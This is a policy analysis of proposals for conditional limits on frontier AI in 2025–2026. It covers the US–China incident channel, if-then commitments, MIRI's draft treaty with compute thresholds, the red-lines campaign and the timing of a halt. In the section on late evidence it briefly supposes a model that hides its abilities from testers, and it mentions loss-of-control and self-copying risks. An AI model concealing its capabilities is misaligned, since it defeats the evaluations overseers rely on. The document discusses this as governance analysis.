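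Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster, made the most practical Chinese suggestions in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Drawing on conversations with people involved in the negotiations, the commentary proposed that the November talks first settle which risks count as major and which model behaviours count as serious loss of control. Second, the governments would decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one of them failed to report. Third, it proposed bringing more countries into the discussion. The commentary is not official policy, but it addresses most of the questions that the September texts left open.

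### Reasons to doubt or expect a deal

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete with each other, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. According to EconoTimes, the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan thought the two countries might begin by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder even that.

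Other analysts put more weight on routine contact. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level talks and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to keep relations stable even if the leaders' personal warmth fades. That stability would matter for AI because the dialogue has so far grown out of trade talks. If the tariff truce collapsed, the governments might stop answering each other's alerts when tension made a misunderstanding most dangerous.

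### Preparation or substitute

The case for treating the channel as preparation is that governments cannot agree on limits until they can exchange reliable information. Yuyuan Tantian argues that without notification there will be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks are changing. The scientists at Venice wanted incident reporting for similar reasons. Officials who have handled several alerts together would also respond faster to a serious one, because they would know whom to call and what evidence to ask for.

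On the other reading, the channel lets both leaders show concern about AI without restricting it. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the countries lack shared criteria for an alert or a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack. Even a well-run channel would carry reports of past incidents, while a trigger like Wagman's needs evidence of what models will soon be able to do.

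Cold War history gives some support to both readings. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, yet their combined arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. The hotline made an accidental war less likely, but limiting weapons required separate negotiations and the political will to finish them.

For now the second reading fits the American side better, since Trump has openly rejected the limits the channel might prepare for. The Chinese side is harder to judge, because its leaders ask for common rules without saying what they would give up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. An agreed list of reportable incidents, with a deadline for each alert and a joint review afterwards, would be a modest result, but later negotiators could build a trigger on it.

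## Who holds the position, why, and where they disagree

The Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, eight days before six American companies signed the White House accord. In it, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests before release, independent evaluators with enough access to assess risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", so the arrangement would include a trigger.

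Under that plan, a model that crossed a threshold would only trigger a meeting of governments. This is easier to accept than a pause because no government has to promise in advance what it will do. By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them.

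The table sets this call beside the other main cases.

| Case | Trigger | Judge | Response | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Each company's own threshold for intolerable risk | The company | Stop unless safeguards bring the risk below the threshold | Tests, safeguards and staff |
| Karnofsky's weapons example (2024) | A model gives a novice a substantial chance of making a catastrophic weapon | The developer, later with outside auditors | Protect the model from misuse and theft, or delay | Tests with a safety buffer |
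| Venice statement (2024) | Early-warning thresholds below agreed red lines | National authorities, with independent experts | The developer must prove safety before going further | Registers, incident reports, an emergency plan |
| British conditions for a law (2024) | Five general conditions | Ministers | Binding duties on a few developers | A government testing institute |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2024–25) | Unacceptable risk in a model above a compute threshold | AI safety institutes | The government makes the developer pause | Audits, chip tracking and inspections |
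| Amodei's testing law (June 2026) | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | The US government, using outside testers | The government may block or reverse a release | Accepted tests and qualified testers |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | Capability thresholds, not yet set | Possibly a new international institution | States meet | Common standards and shared incident reports |
| US–China channel (September 2026) | A serious incident, not yet defined | The government whose model is involved | It notifies the other government | A communication channel |
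| White House accord (September 2026) | A problem that the company's checks reveal | The company, its auditor and its board | The company fixes the problem | Four layers of controls |

Karnofsky's example contains the most definite trigger, but nobody has to follow it. Governments can bind companies, but the triggers they have written are vague or still blank. This is probably because a think-tank author loses nothing by naming a figure of 10 per cent, while a government that agrees to one may one day have to stop a project it wants. Only the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would oblige a government to act on somebody else's finding, and no government has signed it.

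### Who holds which form

AI safety researchers, at METR and elsewhere, came up with the idea of making binding commitments that take effect later. Companies then adopted it. Bengio, Hinton and other scientists recommended it to governments in *Science*, and the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, turned it into a treaty proposal.

The scientists who met in Venice and the leaders who signed the September call put more weight on building institutions first. Scholefield and colleagues describe how two legal scholars, Villalobos and Maas, would do this through a framework convention, a treaty in which states accept general duties and fill in the details later through protocols. The duties can be specific from the start where states already agree and the science is clear, and can stay general elsewhere until there is more "political will" or "technical certainty". To keep the treaty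 from staying too broad to matter, Villalobos and Maas would list the likely protocols in the original text, with dates for negotiating them. This is a useful safeguard against creating a body that can find a danger but has no rules to apply.

Smaller states have their own reasons for building institutions. At a panel in New Delhi in February 2026, the Malaysian minister Gobind Singh Deo described the AI safety network that his country had set up for Southeast Asia. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he wanted discussion of AI risks to outlast individual governments, and states to be able to enforce standards that might otherwise be strong only on paper.

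British ministers have gone furthest in delaying legislation while they gather evidence. Bommasani and colleagues also favored waiting for evidence before imposing the most burdensome rules, as did Dario Amodei until June 2026, when he decided that the risks were clear enough to justify binding tests. The Trump administration also prefers to wait, but it has not said what evidence would change its mind, so it does not hold the evidence-triggered position.

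These groups overlap, and people move between them. Barten once called for a pause, and Karnofsky would now put more of the burden of proof on developers if that were politically feasible.

### The reasons they give

Supporters most often say that people can accept a conditional rule without agreeing on when dangerous AI will arrive. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky wrote that adopting if-then commitments "does not require agreement on whether major AI risks are imminent", a question he called polarised. Barten makes the same argument to governments. Karnofsky also wanted companies to have time to try out tests and protections, drop the ones that failed, and give legislators something that worked. In 2024 he thought it was probably too early for policymakers to make any particular if-then commitment compulsory.

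A related argument is that laws written too early may contain mistakes. British officials warned that a premature law could miss the real risks, and Amodei later said the same about laws that legislators might have written in 2023. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, gave the New Delhi panel an example from aviation. Regulators needed a great deal of research and testing to decide how far other aircraft should stay behind a very large one, such as the Airbus A380, to avoid its turbulence. She used the example to argue that safety rules cannot rest on speculation and that turning science into a workable rule takes a long time.

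The A380 example is a good one, but it supports caution as much as patience. Aviation authorities required wide spacing behind the A380 before anyone had shown that flying closer was dangerous, then reduced it as measurements came in. A regulator who treated frontier AI the same way would start with strict limits and relax them as evidence accumulated, which is closer to what critics of the evidence-triggered position want.

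Scientists and diplomats talk more about cooperation between rivals. Scholefield and colleagues collect the main arguments for international rules over national ones: the supply chain for AI hardware and the harm AI can cause both cross borders, and states that compete without any agreement may neglect safety. At the UN's Geneva meeting in July 2026, the EU's delegation asked governments to base their discussions on "a credible, independent scientific baseline" to avoid a race to the bottom (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). On this view, shared evidence is valuable partly because no single competitor controls it.

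Mathias Cormann, the secretary-general of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, told the New Delhi panel that public trust depends on including everyone and on "objective evidence", and that without that trust even the most powerful AI tools will struggle to win users. He concluded, more plainly than most officials in his position have, that "occasionally we should actually pause" and use the time for testing, monitoring, audits and sharing information. He did not say what finding should start a pause or who should call it.

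Political feasibility is the other reason people give openly, but it leads them to different proposals. Barten chose a conditional treaty because he thought many people would reject an immediate global pause. Klein and Patrick, whom Scholefield and colleagues also discuss, doubt that states will manage even a treaty soon. They point to competition between states and the "painstaking process" of negotiating and ratifying agreements, and expect non-binding declarations and shared norms to come first. A study by Hoffman and others partly supports both views. It found that international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, but that treaties on trade and finance with enforcement mechanisms have done better. A conditional treaty therefore has a better chance of working if a state that breaks it loses access to markets.

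### Reasons that have to be inferred

Companies say they support conditional promises for reasons of safety and planning, and in the hope of shaping good laws. They also have an unstated motive, which is that a conditional promise lets a company keep building until its model reaches a threshold the company usually sets itself. eWeek, in *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, reported that AI companies generally resist outside oversight because they think their growth depends on freedom to innovate, though they are willing to make looser, voluntary commitments.

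OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their pause clauses as their models improved, which is consistent with commercial interest. But commercial interest does not explain why Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had proof that the model was dangerous, or why Amodei has since asked for a law that would let the government block his company's releases. Commercial interest probably has more influence on which conditions a company will accept than on whether it accepts any.

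The countries behind the September call may have another unstated motive. The United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are based, did not sign. Most of the countries that did sign would lose little if a threshold stopped a frontier model, and they would gain a seat at the meeting that followed. No signatory has given this as a reason, and some, such as Canada and Germany, have AI companies to protect. Still, the countries that would lose most from a limit have been the slowest to support a common trigger.

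Britain's reasons require less guesswork because its business secretary has said openly that the country might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a strict law alone.

### Where the burden of proof changes sides

People who want a prohibition first would also use evidence, but to decide when AI development may resume. The best-known example, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, appeared on 22 October 2025. Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text, a single sentence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public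 strongly supports it.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the statement's signatories as the broadest group to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians and commentators from the left and right. The statement had more than 130,000 signatures by February 2026, according to Digital Watch. Hinton had helped recommend if-then commitments a year and a half before the statement came out, so at least one prominent scientist has supported both approaches.

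The two positions are partly compatible, because the statement would ban only superintelligence and a government could still regulate weaker models with triggers. But it is hard to say where weaker models end and superintelligence begins. A company that trains a slightly better model every few months may never start a project called superintelligence. The statement's conditions for lifting the ban are also hard to apply. If most computer scientists thought a design was safe and a large minority did not, somebody would have to decide whether that was a broad consensus.

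The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, tries to solve the first of these problems in a draft treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leading figures. The draft prohibits the steps that lead towards superintelligence, because nobody knows which step would produce it. If a developer exceeds the treaty's limits without permission, states must assume that it is trying to build superintelligence, which reverses the burden of proof.

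Under the treaty, states would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. They would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new international agency before the runs began, and smaller runs would need no approval. The ceiling for further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10²³ FLOP. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, states would also have to move every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s into sites that the agency monitors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private owners.

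The two sets of limits reinforce each other. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach the reporting level in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach the banned level. Better training methods gradually weaken any fixed compute threshold, so the agency's director could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's executive council approved it.

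The ban also contains a trigger. The agency would monitor the training runs that states had reported, and it could pause a single run or a whole class of them if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, by contrast, stops only the model that the institutes have judged, which may help a rival with a similar one. MIRI's solution is better on this point, but it would give great power to a 15-member council that decides by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, which the United States and China would be unlikely to accept.

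MIRI's staff, the best-known advocates of a halt, say that they are not experts in international law and that their figures are guesses. They are much surer about the timing, and in a note to the draft they advise against letting AI research continue while governments keep the option of shutting it down later. MIRI's technical governance team is nevertheless working on proposals for governments that prefer this conditional approach.

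### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines has support from both PauseAI, which wants to stop frontier development, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Its organisers launched it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025 and asked governments to agree on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed.

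The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Red lines resemble if-then commitments in that a government that accepted one would be bound immediately, but a developer would notice it only when its system came close to the line. Unlike a red line, however, the tripwire in an if-then commitment leaves the developer a way to continue.

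The organisers argue that rivals can agree on red lines because these are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Even hostile governments want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. One of their examples supports this, since the United States and China had already agreed that AI should not control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But that agreement did not require either country to give up a product or a lead in technology, whereas a limit on what frontier models can do might require them to give up both.

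The campaign does not endorse any particular red line. It offers examples and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, which helps explain how PauseAI and Z.ai could both sign. Musk, Altman and Amodei did not sign, according to eWeek, which noted that all three had supported earlier letters without binding rules. Some of their senior colleagues did, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton.

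By early December 2026, with less than a month left, governments had announced no agreement of the kind the campaign wanted. None seemed imminent either, since on 24 November António Guterres had asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). That timetable runs almost to the end of 2027, and The Stack points out that even then the UN would have very limited power to enforce any rules itself.

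Weaker forms of the campaign's ideas have made some progress. The September call included capability thresholds. In November, policymakers, researchers and developers met in Paris and found common ground on incident reporting, verification and strict standards for evaluation. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) begins its list of commitments with a shared framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. Such a framework would help governments recognise when a model had crossed a red line, but they would first have to define the red line.

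Meanwhile, the campaign's scope has grown. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report by The Future Society, which helped launch the call, covers loss of control and cyberattacks but also autonomous weapons, human rights and justice. A government that might accept a narrow limit on self-copying models could refuse one packaged with rules on surveillance or weapons.

### What the polls measure

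Signatures show how strongly some people feel but don't measure how many others agree. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz reports that when the Future of Life Institute polled the public on its own statement, 64 per cent agreed with it and 5 per cent supported the status quo.

Only 5 per cent chose the status quo, which suggests that few Americans are content with how companies develop AI now. The 64 per cent who agreed with the statement are harder to interpret, because a person could support prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe and still want weaker models to remain free of limits until evidence of danger appears. People who favour conditional limits could be in this group or among the 31 per cent who neither agreed nor chose the status quo. The Institute campaigns for the prohibition, which is a reason to look closely at how it worded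 the question.

The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys measure only awareness of extinction risk, so the rise they record does not show that support for any treaty has grown.

A poll on the evidence-triggered position would have to offer it as a separate answer. Respondents could choose whether governments should stop the development of more powerful AI now, agree now to stop it if independent tests find a specified danger, or leave the decision to companies. The poll would also need to specify the danger and who would test for it, because people who support stopping when tests find a danger might think differently if the tester were the company or a foreign government.

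### Evidence that comes too late

MIRI's staff argue against waiting because they are "not confident the situation will get much clearer before it's too late". The UN's scientific panel gave a similar warning in July 2026 but did not recommend a ban.

How much this matters depends on how often a usable warning would arrive in time. Suppose a halt causes a loss of 100 units whenever states impose it, and AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 10,000 units unless they do. Halting now means a loss of 100, while waiting means no loss if AI is safe, a loss of 100 if it is dangerous and the warning comes in time, and a loss of 10,000 if it is dangerous and the warning doesn't.

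If a usable warning would come in 95 per cent of the dangerous cases, waiting has an expected loss of about 60 units and is the better choice. If it would come in 80 per cent, the expected loss from waiting rises to 208 and states should halt now. Waiting and halting have equal expected losses at about 91 per cent. That break-even rate falls to 53 per cent if the disaster would cause a loss of 2,000 units, and rises to 99.9 per cent if the loss would be a million.

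This explains why two people can read the same test results and disagree about waiting. Somebody who mainly fears large cyberattacks can accept a fairly unreliable alarm, but anyone who fears human extinction needs one that almost never fails. Nobody who runs evaluations today claims to have such an alarm. The calculation omits an argument for waiting, which is that a halt begun now would probably last longer, and so do more harm, than one begun later, when researchers knew more.

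Supporters of triggers reply that safety buffers, early-warning thresholds and forecasts can all provide earlier warning, and that a treaty negotiated in advance needs less of it. These answers are convincing for dangers that develop in visible steps, as hacking ability has. Testers could watch it improve over two years, and the attack on Hugging Face served as a warning but did little damage. The answers are much less convincing for a model that hides what it can do, because a buffer works only if testers can tell how far the model is from the threshold. Early evidence also tends to be weak, and Karnofsky found that weak evidence persuades few people outside the company that has it. Critics also doubt that anyone will keep a conditional promise once it becomes burdensome, and Anthropic gave them a good example when it dropped its general promise to delay.

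MIRI's staff also claim that the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". If they are right, the evidence needed to trigger limits already exists, and supporters of conditional limits should now want a halt too. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, came close to saying this in New Delhi. He called for a slowdown until there is broad scientific consensus on safety, and noted that leaders of AI companies were asking for one but could not slow down alone. Supporters of triggers can reply that the evidence is not yet strong enough, but they would have to say what stronger evidence would look like. Most of the governments and companies in the table could not do that.

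### Preparing for limits that nobody may need

People who expect little danger can object that anyone who prepares for a halt already half believes in it. Once governments have negotiated the text, trained the inspectors and registered the chips, imposing a halt becomes much easier. Officials whose jobs depend on the system may also be quicker to see a threat. The agency's mandate could expand too, since the examples of red lines already range from nuclear launch decisions to chatbots that pretend to be human.

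Karnofsky gave a partial reply in his primer. He accepted that today's commitments might address the wrong dangers, but pointed out that many different dangers call for the same protections. A company that secures its model weights against terrorists also makes them harder for a foreign intelligence service or a commercial rival to steal. Similarly, companies can learn from incident reports even if no government ever imposes a limit. Cormann said that 25 organisations in nine countries had already submitted reports under the G7's voluntary code of conduct, and he hoped to see more sharing of failures and near misses.

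The reply does not cover everything that supporters want to build. Inspectors in a rival's data centres and an international body that can order a pause are needed only if a pause is a real possibility. A government that puts the chance of a pause at 1 in 1,000 can understand how conditional promises work and still reasonably refuse to pay for these. For these measures, the critics are right that "preparation", though it sounds neutral, depends on a judgement about the risk.

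A government that declines to prepare is also making a judgement, because it is relying on the danger not appearing or on having enough time to respond from scratch if it does. Both sides have to estimate the risk, so it is more useful to argue about how much each kind of preparation costs and how easily governments can undo it. Incident reports and better security are cheap and would do some good even if the danger never appeared. Chip registers cost more but do not commit anyone to a halt. The power to stop a company's work is the hardest to undo, though a treaty could make it expire unless states voted to renew it. MIRI's draft has such a limit for emergency changes to its thresholds, but not for the ban itself.
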